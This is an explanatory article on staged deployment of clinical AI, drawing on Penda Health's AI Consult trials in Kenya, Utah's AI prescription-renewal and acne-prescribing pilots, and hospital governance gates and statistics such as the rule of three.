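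A hospital can also replace the model without changing anything the clinicians see. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda designed the tool so that one general-purpose model could be swapped for another. Penda set the threshold for alerts mostly by rewording the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each case. If a hospital changes the model or the prompt between two stages, the results that qualified the tool for the next stage came from a version the hospital no longer uses.

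### Accepting too much

Better software should reduce alert fatigue, which leads clinicians to dismiss advice they should follow. But it may worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept advice even when it should be rejected, because people have little reason to keep checking advice that is nearly always right.

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 40 are wrong. A clinician who judges all of them correctly accepts 96%. A clinician who accepts everything unread lets through all 40 errors, yet has an acceptance rate only four points higher. A manager who wanted people to use the tool might even praise the second clinician. A high acceptance rate is therefore no better as proof of safety than a low override rate.

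A hospital needs to know how often clinicians reject wrong advice, which requires someone to judge whether the advice was correct. Researchers did this at Penda after an earlier study there showed that clinicians' responses can change considerably within weeks.

### Coaching at Penda Health

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. Penda gave its clinical officers a first version of AI Consult in February 2024. They had to click a button to get advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, but found many cases in which clinicians had ignored good advice.

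The second version, from January 2025, runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record. A green check means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but they can then continue without changing anything.

Penda randomly gave this version to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered 106 clinicians and nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

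Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the tool's last response on at least one part of the visit was still red. At first the share was 35 to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference. Staff then watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that advice arrived too slowly when many people used the tool at once, a problem that testing had missed. Penda cut the average wait to under three seconds.

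In March it also began active coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and clinicians learned their own "left in red" rate and how it compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits from the whole study. From March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance, so a one-month pilot would have shown little benefit. Penda sped up the tool and began coaching clinicians at about the same time, and clinicians were also gaining experience, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the coaching.

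Coaching clinicians to leave fewer visits in red could lead them to follow bad advice, because that lowers the rate too. Penda reviewed the red alerts before it started coaching and found them generally sound, which makes the risk smaller. It would have to repeat that review after any change to the model or prompt.

The green checks may be a bigger problem. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where the tool's final response on treatment was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. They found errors in the choice of tests about as often when the response was red (29%) as when it was green (31%). A clinician who reads a green check as approval would often be mistaken, and the logs would show no override. Some of these errors are matters of opinion, since two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22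 and 0.29).

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. The clinicians with the tool may have learned to give better care, or to write notes that the model was less likely to flag. Penda could find out which by switching the tool off for a few weeks and having someone observe the visits.

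Korom told TIME that the findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda". Once people are that confident in a tool, it is hard to withhold it from anyone. Fortunately, a randomized trial designed to measure patients' outcomes began four days after the study ended.

### The trial of patients' outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They followed patients for 14 days to see whether treatment had failed, such as when a patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

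Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference could be due to chance. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did.

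The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but that is a large effect to expect from advice clinicians can ignore. A smaller benefit is still possible, since Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. An outside panel attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool, but the trial could not rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

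Averages can also hide a benefit to a few people. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, heard a heart murmur in an infant and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed it without AI Consult. Several cases like this would barely change a failure rate of 2%. A few cases in which bad advice led a clinician away from the right diagnosis would be equally hard to see.

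### Following wrong advice

In the same trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They judged whether the advice was safe and whether the clinician had followed it:

| Panel's view of the advice | Total | Followed fully | Followed in part | Not followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 | 532 | 206 |
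| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians rejected 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate advice and 22% of the safe advice, so they were using some judgment. But they still followed the other 60% of the unsafe or inappropriate advice (25 of 42 pieces) at least in part.

The same clinicians, using the same tool, both rejected safe advice and followed unsafe advice. In absolute terms, they rejected safe advice 206 times, about eight times as often as they followed unsafe advice. The panel considered only 284 of the 1,000 decisions justified, and in most of the others the clinician had followed the advice only in part.

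These figures are suggestive evidence of automation bias, but they don't measure it. There were only forty-two cases, and clinicians who followed part of the bad advice may have followed the harmless part. Some would have made the same mistake without the tool. A cleaner test would give clinicians written cases with deliberately wrong advice and compare their answers with those of colleagues who received no advice. The panel also looked only at red alerts, so its results don't cover errors that the tool marked green.

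A better model could reduce harm even if it made clinicians more trusting. Suppose unsafe advice fell from 42 to 10 in every 1,000 alerts, and clinicians followed all of it without checking. They would follow 10 pieces of unsafe advice, compared with 25 in the trial. The danger is greater where clinicians extend their trust to cases the model handles badly, such as a rare disease or a new clinic with different patients.

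Agweyu and colleagues caution that their results apply to one version of the model and should serve as a benchmark for its time. OpenAI had already released stronger models by the time Korom and colleagues wrote up the earlier study. The trial is a better guide to how clinicians treat AI advice than to the quality of advice from current models.

It also left open whether long use weakens clinicians' own skills, a possibility that Agweyu and colleagues raise, citing an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. Three months at Penda were too short to show such an effect. If skills do decline, comparing clinicians with and without the tool would eventually exaggerate its benefit, unless the comparison group had never relied on the tool.

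### Better notes

The clearest benefit in the Kenyan trial was in the written record. Reviewers read 2,000 notes, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. Results were similar for the treatment plan and the completeness of the note.

But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers were partly grading the model's writing. The researchers found no significant difference in the specific decisions they examined, such as antibiotics for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. A more complete note may help the next clinician, but it is weak evidence that the patient received better care.

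AI note-taking raises the same difficulty. Agweyu and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot randomized trial in Japan in which a language model helped write notes and clinicians checked them. These notes scored better in every domain than notes by clinicians alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. This is encouraging, but a small trial of note quality can't show how often tired clinicians will sign notes with false sentences months after the tool has become routine.

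An invented symptom looks exactly like a real one in a finished note, so someone has to compare a sample of drafts and signed notes with recordings of the visits, count the false statements and omissions, and check which ones the clinician corrected. The share of drafts that clinicians sign without changes is another acceptance rate, which rises both when the drafts improve and when clinicians stop reading them.

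An uncorrected error can also spread from one tool to another. AI Consult bases its advice on what the clinician has written. If a scribe leaves out a drug allergy mentioned in conversation, a tool like this will give advice as though the allergy did not exist, so the two systems may seem to agree only because they share the same mistake.

### From 28 users to 1,028 in Brussels

A university hospital in Brussels added a language model assistant to its Epic record system in two steps (Yuksel, 2025). The assistant runs on the hospital's own computers and answers questions using passages it looks up in the patient's record, other clinical documents and the medical literature. Summarizing, finding information and drafting notes made up more than 70% of its use in the pilot.

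| | Pilot | Whole hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | One month | Five months |
| Users | 28 physicians in nine specialties | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Conversations per user per month | About 17 | About 3 |
| Regular use | 64% used it daily | More than half used it at least weekly |

The pilot physicians used the assistant about six times as heavily as the later users. Some of the 1,028 may have started late, which would exaggerate the gap, but the pilot group was probably also keener. Someone who asks three questions a month has fewer chances than a heavy user to notice that the answers leave things out.

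Voluntary feedback also fell after the pilot. Yuksel suggests that people report less once a tool becomes routine, and recommends adding automated monitoring. The assistant may also have improved, or users may have stopped noticing errors. The decline is therefore not reliable evidence of safety, and neither is a high acceptance rate.

The hospital showed that it could run such a system on its own computers and that staff would keep using it, but the numbers of conversations and users don't measure whether the summaries were right. To measure that, the hospital could check a random sample of summaries against the records every week, and enlarge the sample as use grew. Volunteers can do much of this checking themselves in a pilot of 28 people, but with a thousand users the hospital has to assign someone to do it.

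### Software that renews prescriptions

Utah is testing AI meant to prescribe without anyone confirming each decision. The state's Office of AI Policy can temporarily relax a rule for one company. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

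Doctronic, a New York company, went first, in December 2025. Its AI renews about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. A human doctor must have written the original prescription. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) lists painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder among the exclusions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, under which physicians would review the first 250 patients before any renewal went out and the next 1,000 afterwards.

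Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and considered the other refusals too cautious. So out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing six or seven that physicians wanted more information about, and declined about nine that physicians would have renewed.

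Doctronic also reports that 97% of recommended renewals were found appropriate by at least one of two physicians. This figure is too generous because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had not agreed, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of AI Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It had no robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases. Checking safety before benefits makes sense for safety, but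 it means the state could decide to reduce supervision before it knows whether the program helps anyone take their medicine.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the state had not advanced it simply because time had passed. The state also made the requirements for advancing stricter. Originally, Doctronic could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately, and the office still has to approve the move. Under the old rule, a run of easy blood pressure renewals could have reduced supervision for antidepressants as well. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative found in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

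### Objections to the renewal pilot

In April 2026, the board that licenses Utah's physicians asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, saying it had learned of the program only after the system went live. The state replied that it vets every company's safety plan, and it set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot halted.

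A physician approved every renewal, so the immediate danger was low, and the demand for suspension seems stronger than the early results justify. The complaint about being told late is more persuasive, because the board could have pointed out weak spots, such as a single threshold for all drugs, before the first patient enrolled.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, sees merit in the safeguards. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot a "measured step". But according to TechTarget, she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient, and warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after adoption and those changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

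Doctronic's plans show how this could happen. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the renewals that physicians thought it had wrongly refused. This could help patients, since an unnecessary refusal may leave someone without a drug. But the newly approved cases would be the borderline ones, so the agreement rate from the first phase would not apply to them. It would be sensible to have physicians approve those cases in advance again, even if the rest of the program no longer requires it.

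On responsibility, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that companies must have insurance or cover claims themselves. These rules give an injured patient someone to sue, but they do less to prevent the injury, because a physician whose name is on thousands of renewals may never have seen most of them.

### Software that writes the first prescription

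On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the patient fills out a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
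| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Beyond 500 | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None stated |

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Whether so few patients can establish safety is a separate question. After a critical failure or severe adverse event, physicians go back to approving every prescription. The state says that missing a benchmark stops the advance rather than delaying it, so Nolla stays at its current stage by default. The VA's rollout moved forward by default, and more sites joined the schedule before there were results from Michigan.

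Nolla's software has more authority than Doctronic's, because it makes a diagnosis and starts a treatment. But it can do less damage, because it may prescribe only a few topical drugs, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and must turn away minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. Doctronic's AI makes a simpler decision about drugs that can do much more harm. Utah's stated principle is to demand more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and limiting the drug list is a practical way to apply it.

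*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed on to the experiment. The state has also approved prescription refill pilots by Legion Health and August AI.

### When agreement is the test

Automation bias weakens the main criterion in both pilots. A physician who approves whatever the AI proposes produces 100% agreement, which meets Nolla's 95% target. The physicians are supposed to check the software, but their approvals are also used to decide whether it needs checking. After fifty sensible acne prescriptions, reviewers have little reason to be suspicious of the next one, and people who approve a software agent's actions all day are similarly tempted to approve without checking.

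Using two independent physicians helps, but both can trust the AI too much. Utah could ask them to write down their own diagnosis and treatment before they see the AI's. It could also add test cases with a known error, such as the AI overlooking a pregnancy that the patient mentions halfway through the questionnaire, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of these, a 95% agreement rate is weak evidence that the AI is right.

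In the third stage, no physician will routinely see the other 90% of prescriptions. The program will then depend heavily on patients to report problems. Nolla gives patients free access to a physician at any time, which should encourage them to report problems, but the decline in feedback in Brussels is a reason not to rely on patients' reports alone. A patient whose cream does nothing may cancel the subscription instead of reporting it. Calling a random sample of patients after two months would find failures that nobody reported.

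### Is the time for pilots over?

Some health system leaders think hospitals have piloted generative AI long enough. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*, Mark Mabus of Parkview Health in Indiana says, "It's here. Use it." Parkview introduced AI note-taking systemwide in early 2025. That October it turned on 18 generative features in Epic at once, for all providers in every care setting. Imran Qadeer of Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh describes his hospital's tools as operational programs with defined targets, and reports that they save 50 minutes per nurse per shift.

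There is a reasonable case for this, because a hospital that pilots every minor feature will still be testing last year's version when the next arrives, and patients and staff will lose any benefit the tool would have brought. Many of these tools also draft text that a clinician must approve, so they can do little on their own. Mabus prepared for October as he would for a new record system, with training in each department and support staff on site.

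It is hard to tell which of 18 features help and which cause trouble. Pittsburgh's children's hospital made five changes together in 2002, and researchers still can't say which mattered. Parkview's use rose from about 60,000 tokens a month (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) to 3 million by January 2026, or about two million words. That is little for a whole health system, and the count doesn't measure whether the text was accurate.

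About a third of Parkview's providers use the tools heavily, a third occasionally and a third hardly at all. Mabus hopes to win over the reluctant ones with education. Some may need it, but others may have tried the tools and found errors, and Parkview would learn more by asking them why they rarely use the tools before training them. Mabus also warns of bias and drift, and says restraint will be the hardest task of the coming year.

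Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, reports that other technology chiefs, including those at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health, still refuse to deploy certain kinds of AI. Mass General Brigham also ran a sepsis model silently in nine hospitals before deciding whether to use it. A hospital can use AI for note-taking everywhere and still keep it out of certain decisions, so the two groups of leaders disagree less than the headlines suggest.

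Penda shows that a hospital can build a fair comparison into a rollout at little extra cost, so it can keep learning as it expands access. It gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians and logged what the rest would have seen. Parkview could have turned on nine of its features in half of its departments in October and the other nine in the remaining half, then turned on all of them everywhere in January. Every department would have had new tools from the first day, and Parkview would have had three months of evidence about each set.

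## When is an institution ready for the next stage?

Hospitals can choose from dozens of published frameworks for overseeing AI, but they have almost no evidence about which ones work. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, a review of the literature on acute care, found 77 frameworks. Only 15 included an oversight mechanism such as a committee, and nobody had evaluated whether any of the 77 made AI safer. A hospital therefore has to check each part of a framework against experience with real deployments.

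### Phases borrowed from drug trials

Several schemes copy the phases of drug research. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed an early version. Jacqueline You and colleagues published one with four phases in 2025, which Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe with examples:

| Phase | What the hospital does | Example |
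| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Safety | Runs the model on old records, or silently on live data | A language model reads past notes to find patients who qualify for a clinical trial |
| 2. Efficacy | Connects the model to live care, still mostly hidden, and decides who will act on its output | A model predicts admissions from the emergency department, and staff don't see the predictions |
| 3. Effectiveness | Uses the tool in several settings and compares it with usual care | Stanford and Mass General Brigham compare AI-drafted notes with notes that clinicians wrote |
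| 4. Monitoring | Watches for harm, bias and drift, and repairs or removes the tool | Vanderbilt's staff repeatedly review the hospital's alerts |

The order makes sense because the first stages are the least expensive and safest to learn from. For example, the silent trial in Toronto exposed a file-format fault before any family received a false warning.

The comparison with drugs is also misleading because volunteers take the drug in the first phase of a trial, whereas nobody treating patients sees the model's output in the first phase of this scheme, and few people do in the second. A model can therefore pass "safety" and "efficacy" before any nurse has had a chance to ignore it or trust it too much. The Yale kidney alerts would probably have passed both phases, despite the extra deaths in two of the six hospitals.

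Unlike a drug, software also changes from one phase to the next. Sebin and Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received version updates. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes an alternative called dynamic deployment, in which the model keeps adapting during the trial while researchers monitor its behavior.

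Numbered phases can also give the false impression that every tool should keep gaining authority. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to run AI: silently, with a person reviewing its output before use, with a person reviewing its actions afterwards, or automatically with people handling the exceptions. The paper stresses that a tool need not pass through all four, and that review before use may be the right permanent arrangement for many tools.

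### Continue, modify, roll back or stop

*Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proposes a different scheme for generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging. The hospital decides whether to start a pilot, whether to expand it and whether to keep paying for it. At every point, it also chooses whether to continue, modify, roll back or stop. One department can expand its use of a tool while another goes back to testing.

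The most useful part of the proposal is its distinction between three kinds of threshold:

- A stop rule suspends the tool whatever its benefits. One of Wang and Wang's examples is a statement about the wrong patient that reaches a signed discharge summary.
- A progression criterion governs expansion. A tool that misses one can't spread further, but a safe pilot can go on.
- A value target compares the tool with the current way of working, for instance in minutes saved per note.

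Each threshold needs a denominator, a time window, an owner, someone with authority to act and a planned response. Keeping the three kinds of threshold separate prevents a hospital from letting a good average offset serious errors. Wang and Wang cite an AI note-taking pilot in which clinicians changed only 9% of the text in a typical note. Yet about 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) contained an error that an average quality score would hide and that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

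Wang and Wang call their scheme unvalidated, and little evidence supports some of it. Of the 17 studies they relied on, only one measured the cost of implementation, and only one had any information about continued use, which was limited. Their advice on keeping a tool in use for years therefore rests mostly on their own judgment.

The two schemes are compatible, since a hospital can collect evidence in the order set by the phases and use the recurring decision to determine how to act on it. Hospitals' experience supports several features of both, particularly running a model silently first, comparing patients with and without the tool, and checking each site separately. The number of stages, their length and nearly all the numerical thresholds are matters of judgment, as is the belief that hospitals with gates harm fewer patients than hospitals without them. Sebin and Sebin, who propose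 five gates, acknowledge that there is little evidence for this belief and describe their controls as safeguards that still need testing.

### Is the software ready, and is the hospital?

AHRQ treats choosing a product and preparing the workforce as separate tasks, and a hospital can do well at one and badly at the other. Accurate software is of little use on a ward where nobody has time to respond to it. A gate should therefore cover both:

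| Criterion | What has to be ready | Measure | What the measure can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local accuracy | Software | PPV and share of cases caught, in a silent trial on the next wards | Whether a correct alert helps anyone |
| Earlier problems resolved | Software | Share of serious faults with a repair that has held up in real use | Faults that nobody has reported |
| Failures detectable | Both | Time until staff notice a fault that the hospital introduced on purpose | Faults of a kind nobody thought of |
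| Proper response by users | Hospital | Share of valid output that users act on, and share of wrong output that they reject | Habits that change after the observers leave |
| Staff capacity | Hospital | Minutes of added work per shift, with nights counted separately | Work that moves to another team |
| A tested way back | Hospital | Time to return to the old procedure in a drill | Skills that fade over months |
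| Power to stop | Hospital | Whether a named person can switch the tool off at any hour | Whether that person would dare to |

Users' responses are the hardest to test, because good software makes few mistakes for them to catch. An experiment that Sebin and Sebin cite avoided this problem by giving 457 clinicians advice from a deliberately biased AI. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce the drop. A hospital could run a small version of this test with written cases before each gate.

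People can game criteria of this kind. If managers want nurses to accept 80% of alerts, nurses can reach that target by clicking "accept" more often. The best safeguard is to pair measures so that gaming one worsens the other. A nurse who accepts every alert gets a perfect score on valid alerts and the worst possible score on wrong ones. It also helps if managers don't use the results to judge individual nurses. A project team can still game the criteria by picking an easy ward for the pilot, so someone else should choose the ward.

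The people who check the AI make mistakes too. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a study of AI that extracted data for hospital quality reports, in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the staff. Someone else has to settle such disagreements before the hospital counts them as AI errors.

Staff capacity can be a problem even when the software is right. In an example from Sebin and Sebin, a hospital lowers a threshold to find more cases and sends specialists so many patients that everyone waits longer. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* presents a way to estimate the effect of staff capacity in advance, for models that predict which surgical patients will return to hospital. The simulation follows patients from surgery to discharge and each day selects those at highest risk, up to the number staff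 can see. If staff have time for only five patients a day, correctly identifying a sixth high-risk patient has no benefit.

AI failures can go unnoticed for a long time. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, point out that most patients can't see the AI involved in their care and so are less likely to report its errors. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form, and using the flag brings an AI reviewer into the investigation. This helps only when somebody suspects the AI. A hospital can better test whether staff would notice a failure by deliberately introducing a fault while a second team watches over the patients.

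Joyce and colleagues also recommend preparing a backup procedure for when a tool goes offline. The hospital has to include a night shift when it drills this procedure, and it should repeat the drill every few months because new staff may never have worked without the tool.

### What if the schedule overrides the gate?

A gate has little force once managers have promised a date for the next stage, as the VA did when it scheduled more hospitals before Michigan had produced any results. One remedy is to have permission to use the tool lapse unless somebody renews it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends approvals that remain valid only while stated conditions hold. It also recommends letting somebody outside the deploying team, such as a safety office or a patient organization, trigger a review.

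Who makes the decision matters. Joyce and colleagues advise against having the same people on the teams that deploy and oversee a tool. After a full assessment, a Stanford governance group that includes executives decides whether to deploy a model, according to *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. Executives can pay for whatever the assessment finds missing, but they may also have promised the rollout to their board. A reasonable compromise is to let executives decide when to advance and let a named clinician outside the project stop the tool without their permission. No rule can prevent a determined chief executive from overruling that clinician, but the hospital can require written reasons for doing so.

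### How much can a stage show?

A stage in which nobody comes to serious harm is reassuring, but a short one rules out only high rates of harm. Suppose a tool seriously harms a share *p* of patients. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

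| Cases with no serious harm | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harms this would allow in 20,000 cases a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The true rate may be anywhere below the bound, including zero. The table shows why the same number of cases can be enough for one tool and far too few for another. With 100 patients, the first stage of Utah's acne pilot could rule out a rate above about 3%. That limit may be acceptable when the worst likely outcome is irritated skin, but it would be alarming for a tool that prescribes warfarin.

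If one patient is seriously harmed, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so one case among 500 patients is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. A hospital can also require more than 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/*n* if no patient is seriously harmed.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of 500 patients are over 85, the bound for that group is 7.5%, compared with 0.6% for all 500.

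Seeing no harm is also weak evidence of safety if nobody looked carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule for samples of more than 30, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If reviewers would notice only half of all serious harms, the upper bound on the true rate is twice as high.

Penda's quality team found no unsafe advice in 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult, which would put the rate below about 3%. Sebin and Sebin cite another review of AI advice in Kenyan primary care, in which reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 visits at 16 clinics. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because at that rate only about one in 3,000 random samples of 100 cases would contain no harmful advice. The tool or the patients may have differed,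 or the second group of reviewers may have applied a stricter standard.

The rule is least useful for harms that also happen without the tool. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a plan for a study of a painkiller, calculated that if 1,250 patients had no liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 liver problems were expected even without the drug, so the plan included a comparison group. Patients with sepsis often die whether or not their hospital has an alert, so a hospital can't wait for a stage without deaths. It can apply the rule to harms that reviewers can trace to the tool, but for deaths it needs a comparison group of patients treated without the tool.

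### A worked example: from one ward to ten

A hypothetical hospital has a sepsis alert that pages the ward nurse, who examines the patient and calls a doctor if worried. For 100 days, the alert is live on one ward and silent on nine others. The pilot ward treats 600 patients in that time, and the other nine treat 5,400 in total. The hospital must then decide whether to make the alert live on all ten wards.

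The hospital wrote down its thresholds before the first day. It also decided that if the alert missed a progression criterion, the hospital could expand it only to as many wards as would meet every criterion.

| Criterion | Threshold | Result | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local accuracy on the silent wards | PPV of at least 15%, and at least 55% of sepsis cases caught | 180 of 900 alerts correct (20%); 180 of 300 cases caught (60%) | Yes |
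| Response to correct alerts | Nurses act on at least 80% within 30 minutes | 17 of 20 (85%) | Yes |
| Response to false alerts | Unnecessary antibiotics after no more than 10% | 5 of 80 (6%) | Yes |
| Staff capacity at night | No more than 60 minutes of added work for the night doctor | 90 minutes, projected for ten wards | No |
| Earlier problems resolved | No page to the wrong nurse in 300 tests after the repair | 0 of 300 | Yes |
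| Failures detectable | Staff notice a deliberate interruption within two hours | 40 minutes | Yes |
| A tested way back | Return to manual checks within 30 minutes, day or night | 20 minutes | Yes |
| Power to stop | The named officer answers three unannounced calls, one at night | Answered all three | Yes |
| Stop rule | No serious harm that reviewers trace to the alert | None in 600 patients | Yes |

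The pilot on one ward did not reveal the capacity problem. That ward had one alert a day, and half of the alerts came at night. Nurses called the doctor after 60% of the night alerts, or about once every three nights. But one doctor covers all ten wards at night. Ten wards would produce an average of five alerts a night, leading to three calls of about 30 minutes each. If calls arrive independently, nearly one night in five would bring five or more calls, taking at least two and a half hours.

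The hospital therefore doesn't expand to ten wards, even though the software is ready. Good results on the other criteria can't make up for the missing doctor, because somebody busy with a fifth sepsis call can't attend to a patient bleeding on another ward.

The rule the hospital wrote beforehand allows it to expand to five wards, where the projected extra work is 45 minutes a night. It chooses the four new wards at random and keeps the alert silent on the other five, so it can compare the two groups. It will then measure the night doctor's workload directly, which it could have learned very little about by staying on one ward.

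The other results are also uncertain. A response rate of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. No serious harm occurred among 600 patients, which by the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% for the rate of serious harm. On ten wards, that could still mean about 110 patients a year. The stop rule therefore remains in force during the next stage, when the hospital will have five wards live and collect evidence five times as fast.

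### Aren't the thresholds arbitrary?

Some of these thresholds are more arbitrary than others. The 60-minute limit came from a log of the night doctor's work, which showed about an hour to spare. The 15% threshold came from nurses, who said they could tolerate fewer than six false alarms for each correct alert. The 10% limit on unnecessary antibiotics was closer to a guess, and another hospital might reasonably choose 5%.

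Sebin and Sebin offer no universal thresholds because acceptable rates depend on the patients, the staff and the alternatives. But as in the hard-stop trial, a rule set in advance makes it harder to overlook one bad result among several good ones, even if its threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

A sharp cutoff treats 59 minutes and 61 minutes very differently. *AEGIS* describes a system that allows intermediate outcomes, sorting successive versions of a sepsis model into approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. A hospital could similarly specify in advance a range of results for which it will collect more data before deciding.

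### The cost of waiting

Over 100 days, the five silent wards would have about 167 sepsis cases, and the alert would catch roughly 100 of them. If it saved one in every 50 of those patients, two more patients would die during the wait. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) also warns that a lack of predictive tools can become a gap in care, especially at rural and independent hospitals with vulnerable patients.

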